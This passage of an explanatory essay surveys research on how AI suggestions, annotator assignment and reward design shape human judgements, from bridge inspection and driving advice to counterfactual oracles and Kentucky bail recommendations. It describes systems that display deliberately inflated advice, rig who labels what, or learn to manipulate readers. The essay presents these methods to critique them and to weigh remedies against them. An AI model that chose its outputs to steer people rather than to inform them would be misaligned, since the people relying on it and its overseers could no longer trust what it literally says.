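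In two rows of the table, the learned reward improved although people's choices moved no closer to the target. That shouldn't happen if conformity is what improves the reward. These improvements may be noise, because the researchers judged them from curves based on nine or ten people per group.

A final experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. One question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people judge by the actual outcome. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret, which depends on the quality of the decision. Rewording a question can evidently change people's answers in a direction the designer did not predict.

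### Changed answers or changed values?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. Their experiments can't really test this, because the participants learned the rewards from a tutorial. They had no prior view of what a cartoon coin was worth, so their own values weren't at stake.

The researchers give a good reason to reject one rival explanation, that the training simply taught people the rewards better. If it had, a trained group's choices should have fitted both models better, and they didn't.

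The participants' opinions offer some indirect support. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, those trained in partial return gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7, and those trained in regret gave 6.3. The first group seems to have followed a rule they only partly agreed with, which suggests that training changed their answers more than their convictions. This also means that the data contain choices that participants partly disagreed with, and anyone who later reads those choices as plain preferences will misunderstand them.

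A changed choice doesn't by itself show whether training changed people's preferences or only how they express them. Someone who switches from clip B to clip A may have come to care more about coins, or may have started counting only the points within the clip. Telling these apart requires a task in which people have a stake, such as balancing speed against comfort in a car they will ride in. Researchers could train half the passengers in a preference model and then let everyone choose a driving style for their own journey. If the two groups labelled clips differently but chose the same style, the training would have changed only how the passengers expressed their preferences. The reward functions inferred from the two groups should also agree, provided the algorithm uses the right preference model for each. If the trained passengers also chose a different style from the others, and still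 did so weeks later, that would count against the claim that training changes only expression.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list similar signs of a real preference: it tends to be stable over time, survive a change of wording, predict what the person does and fit their related attitudes. They argue that many answers to value-laden questions, such as whether a response is harmful, lack these signs because people make up a view on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This shows how much the verdicts depended on those annotators, though it doesn't prove that they had no preferences.

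If people form a judgement only while answering, it becomes harder to separate how they express their values from the values themselves, because there is no earlier value for training to leave untouched. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also warn that consistency isn't enough, since an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a repeat test even if the designer meant "emotionally supportive".

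Most preference data for language models compares single responses, where the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears. The van experiments are more relevant to agents that work through many steps. When a model has already suggested a label, it influences text annotators more directly.

### When the model suggests the label

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied 410 online workers who labelled excerpts from community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from New York discussions about health and vaccination, with 20 possible themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw themes proposed by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

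The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent without suggestions and by 81 to 87 percent with them, depending on the presentation. Disclosing on the form that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. People felt more confident with suggestions, but they didn't work faster.

The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the human labels using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from the human labels.

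Some of that change could be improvement, since a suggestion may remind a tired worker of a theme they overlooked. The study has no independent correct answers to distinguish such reminders from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Either way, the measured gain is misleading because the model helped write the answers used to grade it. The suggestions could also change what a researcher concludes about the community. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

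Asking several people is a weaker safeguard when they all see the same suggested answer. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels in 8 percent of cases when they worked alone and 38 percent when the form highlighted the labels in advance. Someone who saw only the 38 percent figure might take it as a sign of reliable work, as the bridge scheduler did when two inspectors accepted the same proposed grade.

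A related problem in tasks with a correct answer is that reviewers can miss errors that take understanding to spot. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check values, supposedly extracted by AI, from tables of companies' greenhouse-gas emissions. People caught 82 percent of the planted errors that looked like misspelt numbers, but only 31 percent of those that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission.

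Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics. The experiment shows what affects the quality of checking, but it can't show how well the same people would have done without suggestions, because everyone saw them.

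### Choosing who judges what

What a model learns can change even if nobody influences any individual judgement. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) considers an organisation that wants a model to reflect its community's views on which AI responses are unsafe. Nobody has time to judge every response, so a collector decides who judges which ones.

In their example, Alice is more likely than Bob to call a response about health unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call one about politics unsafe. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of calling a response unsafe on their stricter subject and a 30 percent chance on the other. If Alice judges a political response and Bob a health response, the collector can expect an average of 0.6 "unsafe" verdicts. Swapping the two raises this to 1.6. Each person still judges one response honestly, but a model trained on the answers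 will tend to be stricter.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on existing datasets in which many people had rated the same items. Their collector used people's past judgements to predict how each person would rate a new item, then chose who would rate each item to push the ratings up or down. Each person's workload, the number of judges per item and, where it applied, the judges' demographic mix stayed the same. The collector never saw the current judgements before assigning the work.

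In one test with conversations between people and AI, the share of responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16 to 72 percent. In three other tests, the rise was only 5 to 9 percentage points, and at least one of these rises could be due to chance. When people rated danger in traffic videos, the collector could move the model's scores about 3.5 points up or down on a 100-point scale. The effect vanished when the researchers shuffled which past judgement belonged to which video, so it depended on knowing what kind of content each person judged harshly.

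Even a collector with no agenda affects the result. In the largest conversation test, models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed on 13 percent of decisions. The manipulated assignment seemed to lower the share of unsafe flags by 5.5 percentage points when compared with two of the neutral assignments, but to raise it by 6.1 points when compared with six others.

The most promising remedy was to fix half the assignments in advance by a public rule that ignores past judgements. In the video task, this cut the gap between the upward and downward models from 7.0 points to 2.8 without discarding any ratings. Requiring each person to judge a set mix of content also helped with the videos, but not clearly with the conversations. These results came from simulations with recorded judgements, and a real collector would need a history for each participant. An audit that counted only how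 many judgements each person and group supplied would miss the manipulation, so Liu and colleagues recommend also recording the assignment rule and what the collector knew when applying it.

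## Advice that informs and advice chosen for its effect

GPT-4's suggestions changed the labels people gave, though nobody had chosen the suggestions for that purpose. A designer can also choose advice in order to change people's labels, and the person reading it may have no way to tell.

Suppose the bridge inspector's form displays a grade of 4. This could be a prediction that bridges like this usually get a 4, which can be checked against the records. It could be a recommendation to enter 4, which is sound if the bridge ought to get a 4. Or the designer may want a 3 and have noticed that this inspector always enters one grade less than the tool suggests, so the tool displays a 4. In that case the 4 is there only for its effect on the inspector, and is neither a forecast nor the grade anyone wants in the report.

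Advice chosen for its effect treats the inspector as a component in a control system. An engineer who knows that a valve stops short of its setting turns the dial a little further, and a designer who knows how inspectors respond to advice adjusts the advice in the same way. The inspectors' right to refuse doesn't change this, because the designer's model includes their refusals. If inspectors reject one suggestion in five, the designer can shift the other four to get the intended average grade.

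A designer can anticipate how people will react to advice and still intend it to inform. A designer who replaces "spalling" with "flaking concrete" is thinking about the inspector's reaction, but wants the inspector to understand the message and would happily explain the choice. Advice chosen for its effect may stop working once someone explains the choice.

### Working backwards from the wanted answer

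Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, calculate what an adviser should say to someone who only partly follows advice. In their model, a person starts with an estimate *μ*, receives the advice *S* and settles on a weighted average:

D = (μ + wS) / (1 + w),

where *w* is the weight of the advice relative to the person's own estimate. An adviser who wants the decision *D* to equal a target *r* should therefore say

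S = r + (r − μ) / w.

Suppose the right grade is 4, the form accepts halves, and the inspector leans towards a 3 and gives the tool equal weight (*w* = 1). If the tool suggests a 4, the inspector ends up at 3.5. To get a 4, the tool has to suggest a 5. Liu and Sinchaisri also let the target *r* stand for an institution's own objective instead of the truth, in the same formula. An authority short of money could turn an inspector's 4 into a 3 by suggesting a 2.

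The paper is mainly about people who may also consult a personal assistant such as ChatGPT. If the inspector always asked an assistant, got a 3 and gave that answer equal weight too, the tool would have to suggest a 6, which isn't on the scale. If the inspector asked only half the time, no single suggestion would work in both cases. The best compromise, about 5.3, leads to a grade of about 4.2 without the assistant and 3.8 with it.

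Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game with 69 people. Shifting the advice to offset the assistant's error reduced the average error of people's final forecasts but didn't eliminate it. They used a simple correction based on the assumption that people would drop their own first guess, but people gave it about a third of the weight.

### Speed advice for drivers

In dense traffic, braking and accelerating create stop-and-go waves that travel back through the cars behind. A single car driven steadily can damp such a wave. Automated cars can do this, but a display that advises a human driver would be easier to introduce.

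*PeRP* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) presents such an adviser and tests it in a simulation of 40 cars on a circular road, one of which received advice. A planning program trained by reinforcement learning picks the speed the car should drive and holds it for a set period, because people need two or three seconds to notice an instruction and act on it. A hold that is too short gives drivers no time to adjust, while one that is too long leaves them following outdated advice. The average speed was 8.2 metres per second (about 30 km/h) with a two-second hold and 6.7 with a ten-second hold. However, the simulated driver reacted instantly, so the simulation couldn't show how much a real driver gains from extra time.

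Another program infers how the driver treats advice. Hasan and colleagues trained it on simulated drivers who kept close to the advised speed or stayed about 2.5 or 5 metres per second above or below it. Its input is a two-second record of the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. It compresses this record into two numbers, then tries to reconstruct the record from them. The program isn't given the driver's habit, but the habit affects the record enough that drivers with different habits mostly end up with different pairs of numbers.

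A correcting program then uses the two numbers to adjust the planner's speed before the driver sees it. Its reward at each step is

d − |d − c|,

where *d* is the speed the driver actually drives and *c* is the speed the planner chose. The advised speed doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the planner chooses 8 metres per second and the driver always goes 2.5 slower than advised. Displaying 8 produces a speed of 5.5 and a reward of 5.5 − 2.5 = 3. Displaying 10.5 produces a speed of 8 and a reward of 8. Training therefore favours displaying 10.5, a speed that nobody wants this driver to reach. The formula gives no matching reason to lower the advice for a fast driver, since any speed above 8 also earns 8.

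In the simulation, the personalised advice raised the average speed by up to 22 percent over advising one constant speed. The gain over the planner alone was about 4 percent with a five-second hold and less than half a percent with a two-second hold.

Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*, then trained new correcting programs on simulated drivers who also reacted two to six seconds late. Sixteen volunteers, aged about 23 on average, tested the programs in a driving simulator with holds of five, seven and ten seconds. With the programs, a score that rewards fast and steady driving was 17 to 40 percent higher than with the planner alone.

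Those figures are for the better of two versions at each hold length, one that inferred the driver's habits and one that didn't. Inferring habits added little. The version that didn't infer them scored higher with the two shorter holds, and the version that did beat the planner by only 4 percent with a five-second hold. Some of the gain may come from other changes, such as a reward that counted the speed and spacing of all the cars, so the study doesn't establish how much the offsets contributed.

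Both versions nevertheless learned to compensate for drivers who deviated from the advice. In a simulated run with a driver who stayed 2.5 metres per second below the advised speed, both advised higher speeds to make up the difference. A designer can apparently get advice chosen for its effect without modelling each person individually, by training the system on simulated people who deviate and rewarding it for the result.

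The volunteers noticed some of this. In interviews reported in *Lessons in Cooperation* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), one driver described advice that jumped between about 15 and 60 miles per hour, which kept the car at a speed somewhere in between, and wondered why the display didn't just show that speed. In another trial, the same driver admitted to "gaming the system" by expecting a low speed to follow a high one. Eight of the 16 volunteers said they would ignore the advice in some form because they had lost trust in it. The researchers call such indirect advice manipulative and recommend against it.

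### Boxes that workers will use

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, tested a milder approach in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give the example of items that fold or compress to fit into a smaller box. At other times the prescribed arrangement was too awkward, and workers lost time switching to a larger box.

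Sun's team trained a model to predict which orders would end in a larger box, and had the algorithm prescribe a larger one for those orders from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. The study covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018, according to its abstract (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022). Among the packages the model picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the time saved was worth more than the extra cardboard, and that the algorithm could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year.

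The shorter packing time is better evidence than the drop in switching, because people will disagree less with an instruction that has been changed to match what they were already doing. Unlike the 10.5 on the driver's display, the recommendation to use a larger box was meant literally, and a worker who followed it exactly produced the result the designers wanted. A designer can therefore anticipate people's behaviour and still give a straightforward recommendation.

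Grand-Clément and Pauphilet generalise the idea. In their model, a person follows each recommendation with probability *θ* and otherwise does what they would have done before. Suppose a bridge repair in two visits is worth 10 if the crew makes both visits and −10 if it skips the second, while an ordinary repair is worth 6. If the crew returns with probability *θ*, the two-visit repair is worth

10θ − 10(1 − θ) = 20θ − 10,

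which is more than 6 only if *θ* is above 0.8. For a less reliable crew, the tool should recommend the ordinary repair, although the two-visit repair would be the best decision for anyone sure to finish it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if a designer ignores this, even rare departures can make the result far worse than both the algorithm's plan and the old practice.

### What the training rewards

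The training objective determines which grade the tool shows the inspector who leans towards a 3 and gives the tool equal weight. The right grade is still 4. If the designers reward the tool for accuracy, measured by a later independent examination of the bridge, it will learn to show a 4. If they reward it when the inspector's final grade is right, it will learn to show a 5. If they reward conformity, meaning how closely the final grade matches the suggestion, it will learn to show a 3, the only grade this inspector would accept unchanged. The inspector sees only the suggested grade and can't tell which reward the designers used.

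A packing algorithm rewarded only for preventing workers from switching to a larger box could prescribe the largest box for every order. This is a risk of rewarding conformity, which is tempting because conformity is easy to measure.

A reward for accuracy is safer, as long as the advice can't affect the answer used to check it. If the authority compares the tool's prediction with the inspector's signed grade, the tool can score just as well by swaying the inspector as by describing the bridge accurately. Two theoretical proposals try to remove this reward for influence.

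### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume the worst, that it is clever enough to manipulate anyone who reads its answers. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. A person asks for a number that events will later reveal, such as a company's profit.
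2. The oracle gives an answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
3. In most cases people read the answer, but only after the system has shut the oracle down with a reward of zero.
4. Occasionally the system hides the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. It then waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

With *F* as the real figure, *o* as the answer, and *E* equal to 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, a suitable reward is

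R = −E(F − o)².

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't gain from the answer's effect. Its best strategy is to give the value of *F* it expects if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. A network rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be accurate only because publishing it had raised the profit.

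The drawback of the counterfactual oracle is that it doesn't predict what will happen once people have read its answer. In the experiment, its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. This drawback doesn't matter when people ask about dangers. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, a warning about a future risk ought to prove false because people acted on it.

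Erasures also have practical drawbacks, since someone has to do without the answer each time and the oracle learns only from those cases. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle plans with, so the answers would presumably depend on how good that model is. An automatic system must also be able to score the answers. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first may end up predicting a world influenced by the second one's answer.

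In the bridge authority's case, the choice of *F* would matter a great deal. If *F* is the inspector's signed grade, the oracle predicts the grade an unaided inspector would enter, including any mistakes inspectors tend to make.

### Removing the reward for changing someone

Advice given over months can also change the person who receives it. A recommendation system rewarded for each click may get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable than by serving the tastes they already have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove the incentive to change users' tastes.

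The designers first decide which parts of the world are "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they ought to be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. A person's political beliefs are one example. The designers then draw a diagram of causes and effects, and find every path by which the system's action could earn a reward by changing something delicate. Next they choose a default, such as a policy they trust, and estimate how the delicate part would develop under it. Finally, they calculate the reward for each possible action as if the delicate part had developed in that default way. If *a* is the action, *Z* the delicate part and *U* the total reward, training uses

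U(a, Z under the default) instead of U(a, Z under a).

Changing the person then earns nothing, because the calculation leaves the change out.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short path. An ordinary program learns to push the person into the river and collect the 10 points. When the calculation holds the person's position fixed, pushing brings no benefit, so the program takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one. The method removes the incentive to cause a change but still lets the program use one that happens anyway.

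The second experiment simulated a recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The method slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues therefore stress that the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They also stress that this stability is hard to prove.

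Designers also give up any reward that would have come through the forbidden path, even from changes the person would welcome. They need a correct causal diagram and some way to observe states of mind. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't measure the effect along one path, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. They must also decide on moral grounds what counts as delicate, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

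Speed advice shows a limit of the method. All advice works by affecting what the driver does, so a designer who cut every path through the driver would leave nothing to reward. The designer could instead treat only the driver's lasting habits as delicate, and not the current speed. The system would then get no reward for making drivers more obedient over time, but it could still be rewarded for exploiting their existing habits, for example by displaying 10.5 to someone who already drives 2.5 below the advice.

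### When the literal message is wrong

Advice chosen for its effect can help people. If offsetting one driver's habit smooths the traffic, everyone behind benefits, and probably that driver does too. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) provide evidence from a different kind of advice in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people would use an AI system's suggestions, then changed the confidence the system displayed. In four tasks with hundreds of participants, showing the system as more confident than it was could improve people's final answers, even when the original confidence had been accurate.

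People may also agree to such advice. Someone who sets their own watch five minutes fast has chosen a false message for its effect and deceives nobody else. Some of the drivers in *Lessons in Cooperation* said they would use a speed adviser if it had proven benefits for society, such as a cleaner environment. But agreeing to follow advice for the common good doesn't obviously include agreeing to a display that overstates the intended speed.

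*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of hoping to avoid it. One of its tests is whether people still endorse the course of events when they look back on it. Nudging a driver through a jam would pass if the driver was glad of it afterward. Used alone, the test would also pass a system that had changed people until they approved, which may be why the paper adds limits on manipulation and calls for people's values to stay grounded in accurate beliefs.

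The main objection to advice chosen for its effect is that nobody can rely on its literal meaning. A driver who usually stays 2.5 metres per second below the advised speed may decide to follow it exactly, and will then drive at 10.5 when the planner wanted 8. A trainee who reads old suggestions to learn how to grade bridges will learn from inflated numbers. An inspector who disagrees with a suggested grade of 5 can't tell whether the tool has found worse damage or has allowed for the inspector's caution.

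Disclosure solves part of this problem but can cancel the effect. Liu and Sinchaisri assume that people don't decode the adviser's message. But if the inspector learns that the tool has added a grade, they can subtract it and average the remaining 4 with a 3. The result is 3.5, the same as with the honest suggestion. The designer could add a larger offset, but the inspector could learn to subtract that too.

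The display could show drivers the target speed and tell them that they usually drive 2.5 metres per second below it, leaving them to correct the habit themselves. The simulator study displayed only an advised speed, so it doesn't show whether drivers would correct the habit if told about it.

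## When a person is free to ignore advice

An inspector who suspects that the tool has inflated a grade can still enter a different one. Defenders of advisory tools often cite this right, but its value depends on what happens to people who override the tool.

### The right to refuse and the cost of refusing

Advice is *formally ignorable* if no rule requires the person to follow it, which anyone can check by reading the rules. It is *practically ignorable* if the person can reject it without losing much time or pay, taking on much risk, or making the work much less likely to be accepted later. Checking this requires finding out what happened to people who rejected the advice.

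The *deviation cost* is whatever a person loses by departing from the advice, apart from the merits of the case. For the bridge inspector, it includes the second form and the call from the office, but not the danger that the bearing fails, which would be the same if the tool had suggested nothing. It also includes the extra blame for going against the suggestion, but not the blame an inspector would face anyway for leaving a failing bridge alone.

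People can in practice ignore an officially binding rule that everyone breaks without consequences, but a busy person will rarely reject an optional suggestion when doing so takes an hour.

A tool has *de facto control* when the final output follows its suggestion even where the person's own information supports a different one. The *adherence rate*, the share of cases in which the final output matches the suggestion, can't establish this alone. If the tool and the inspector would independently give the same grade to ninety bridges in a hundred, the rate could be 90 percent without the tool influencing any grade. Who is in control shows in the final grades of the other ten, where the two would disagree. The deviation cost doesn't establish control either, since a stubborn inspector may fill in the second form every time, and an inattentive one may accept every suggestion even if refusing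 takes a single click.

The definition is hardest to apply when the tool has information the person lacks. Suppose an inspector's own observations suggest a 4, but the inspector accepts a 3 because the tool has compared the bearing with thousands of similar ones. Changing one's mind for a good reason is learning, so a single case like this is not evidence of control. It would be evidence of control if the inspector would have signed for a 3 whatever they had seen or felt on the bridge.

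### Why people in charge approve what others propose

Economists described a similar gap between rights and control inside companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but often have limited control of it.

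In their model, a principal, such as a chief executive, has the right to choose a project, and an agent, such as a division manager, looks into the options. The projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Both probabilities depend on how much effort each puts in. An informed principal picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, he proposes *his* favourite, and she does best to approve it, provided their interests overlap enough. Her expected benefit, before the cost of her own investigation, is

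E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B,

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project and *α* is the fraction of that value she gets on average from the agent's favourite. The agent has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e, although the principal could overrule him every time.

The bridge inspector corresponds to the principal, and the tool to the agent. Suppose the tool always has a suggestion (*e* = 1), and the inspector has time to examine one bridge in five thoroughly enough to judge it independently (*E* = 0.2). The tool then has real authority over 80 percent of the grades. If the inspector would change one suggestion in ten after a thorough examination, about 8 percent of all bridges get a grade the inspector would have rejected. The inspector has broken no rule and may have no better way to use the time.

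Overload and urgency both give the agent more influence. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates more briefly when there is less time before a product becomes obsolete, and approves the proposal without checking when they trust the agent enough. An inspector with six more bridges to visit has the same reasons to sign without checking.

The comparison fails in one respect. In a company, people who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat, as a way of promising not to interfere. The prospect of being overruled doesn't affect software this way, so an authority that overloads its inspectors loses control of the grades without getting more effort in return.

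Aghion and Tirole also warn against measuring real authority by how often a principal overrules an agent, since an agent who expects a refusal may not make the proposal. Similarly, workers at Alibaba overruled a packing algorithm less often once its recommendations accounted for their likely objections.

Even a well-informed person may leave a mistake uncorrected. In an extension of the model, reversing a project after it has started lowers the principal's payoff by a fixed amount, so she corrects a mistake only if she gains more than that by doing so. Similarly, an inspector who knows the right grade may still have to decide whether entering it is worth the trouble.

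### How a penalty changes the decision

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyzes what happens when going against a recommendation carries its own penalty. A person chooses between a safe and a risky action without knowing whether the outcome will be good or bad. In the bridge example, the safe action is to send a crew (a grade of 4), the risky action is to leave the bridge alone (a grade of 3), and the bad outcome is a failing bearing.

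Let *c₁* be the cost of sending a crew that finds nothing to mend, *c₂* the cost of leaving a failing bearing alone, and *p* the chance that it is failing. Leaving the bridge alone has an expected cost of p·c₂, and sending a crew costs (1 − p)·c₁. The inspector should leave the bridge alone if

p·c₂ ≤ (1 − p)·c₁, which is the same as p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If a needless trip costs 1 and a missed repair costs 3, the threshold is 1/4, or 0.25.

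Now suppose the tool suggests sending a crew, and an inspector who rejects this advice and turns out to be wrong suffers an additional loss *d*. A missed repair then costs the inspector c₂ + d, and the threshold falls to

p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d).

With *d* = 2 this is 1/6, or about 0.17. If an inspector puts the chance of failure at 0.2, the expected cost to the authority is 0.6 for leaving the bridge alone and 0.8 for sending a crew, so the inspector should leave it. The inspector's estimate hasn't changed, but their personal expected cost of leaving the bridge alone has risen to 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, so they send a crew.

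The inspector who felt the deck jolt has the opposite problem. The tool suggests a 3, so the inspector would have to explain a wasted trip. This adds the extra loss d to a needless trip and raises the threshold to (c₁ + d) / (c₁ + c₂ + d), or 0.5. An inspector who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the bearing is failing would leave it alone, even though a 25 percent chance is enough to justify sending a crew.

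McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat penalty for any deviation from the advice, even when the person turns out to be right. The table shows how the two kinds of penalty move the threshold when each equals 2.

| Tool's suggestion | Cost of rejecting it | Inspector sends a crew if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either | None | 25% |
| Send a crew | 2, only if the inspector is wrong | 17% |
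| Send a crew | 2, always | 0% |
| Leave the bridge | 2, only if the inspector is wrong | 50% |
| Leave the bridge | 2, always | 75% |

A penalty for being wrong doesn't deter someone who is certain, because that person doesn't expect to incur it. Paperwork deters even that person, because every override requires it, whether right or wrong. If the flat cost rose above 3, the inspector would accept a suggested 3 even when sure that the bearing was failing. An authority that never punishes mistaken overrides may therefore still suppress the best-informed ones by requiring a tedious form.

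The extra loss can also come from how a person weighs outcomes, even if an employer imposes no penalty. According to prospect theory, a long-standing theory in psychology, people compare outcomes with a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that someone who takes the recommendation as the reference point will choose exactly as if there were a penalty for mistaken deviations. If a missed repair costs 3, a person who weighs losses about 1.7 times as heavily as gains behaves as though *d* were 2. Abolishing the second form wouldn't remove this loss.

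One institutional cause is penalties, which McLaughlin and Spiess expect to fall mostly on people who ignore cautious advice and take a risk. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is seldom sued, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The bridge inspector may be an exception, since a repair crew that finds nothing to fix reports it the same day, while a neglected crack can stay hidden for years.

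### Separating information from pressure

A recommendation also contains information that people should respond to. An inspector who changes a grade because the tool has detected a real danger is using the advice as intended. McLaughlin and Spiess separate this effect from the deviation cost. The information changes the inspector's estimate of *p*, while the deviation cost changes the threshold the inspector compares it to.

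One of their examples shows both effects at once. Suppose the inspector's evidence and the tool's evidence are independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bearing is failing if they add up to at least 1. An inspector working alone with evidence of 0.2 puts the chance of failure at 0.2. The tool suggests a crew whenever its number is above 0.5. That suggestion doubles the inspector's estimate to 0.4, because it rules out the lower half of the tool's range.

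With the same costs as before, an inspector working alone sends a crew when their evidence is above 0.25. A suggestion to send one lowers this cut-off to 0.125 through the information it carries, and a penalty of 2 for mistaken deviations lowers it further to about 0.083. The suggestion therefore changes the decision whenever the inspector's evidence lies between 0.083 and 0.25. The information accounts for three quarters of these changes and the penalty for one quarter. The signed reports would show only that inspectors who received the suggestion sent more crews.

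Advice can't make people's decisions worse on average if they interpret it correctly and can ignore it without penalty. A penalty for deviating removes that guarantee. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the authority's losses never fall as the penalty grows, and that any recommendation can be worse than none when the penalty is heavy and the tool has much less information than the person. As a remedy, they suggest withholding some recommendations.

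The result assumes that the designer and the person agree on how bad each mistake is. If they don't, the added pressure may bring decisions closer to what the designer wants while making them reflect less of what the person knows.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

To measure the effect of a recommendation separately from that of a prediction, researchers need a case in which people already had the prediction and later also received a recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found one in Kentucky's courts. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer describes the case to a judge by phone, and the judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money bail to be released. During the study period, March 2011 to June 2013, the officer could also report a risk level. A checklist gave each defendant 0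 to 24 points for the risk of missing court or committing another offence, and the judge heard only whether the total was low, moderate or high.

In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, who had 14 points or more. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk."

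Risk levels were calculated the same way as before. If recommendations affect judges only by conveying a prediction, judges who already knew the risk level should have kept making the same decisions. If recommendations also change the consequences a judge faces for a mistake, lenient decisions should have become more common, but only for defendants the recommendations covered.

Albright first compared the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, using about 131,000 cases. Lenient decisions rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent for the low- and moderate-risk group, with no similar rise for the high-risk group.

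She then compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point cut-off, whose underlying risk is nearly the same. After the reform, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Besides the recommendation, judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and previous felony convictions were more common just above the cut-off. But both of those differences existed before the reform, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, that is an increase of about 40 percent.

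The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which they had previously been free to leave out of their conversations. If some judges were hearing the risk level for the first time, part of the increase came from new information.

To find out how large that part might be, Albright turned to the cut-off between low and moderate risk. There the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, so any gap reflects how much judges use the label. The gap was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already considered the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. Let *L* be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The recommendation's own effect in marginal cases is then

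6.2 − 0.2 × L.

Albright's other estimates put *L* between 0 and 8.1 points, so the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions.

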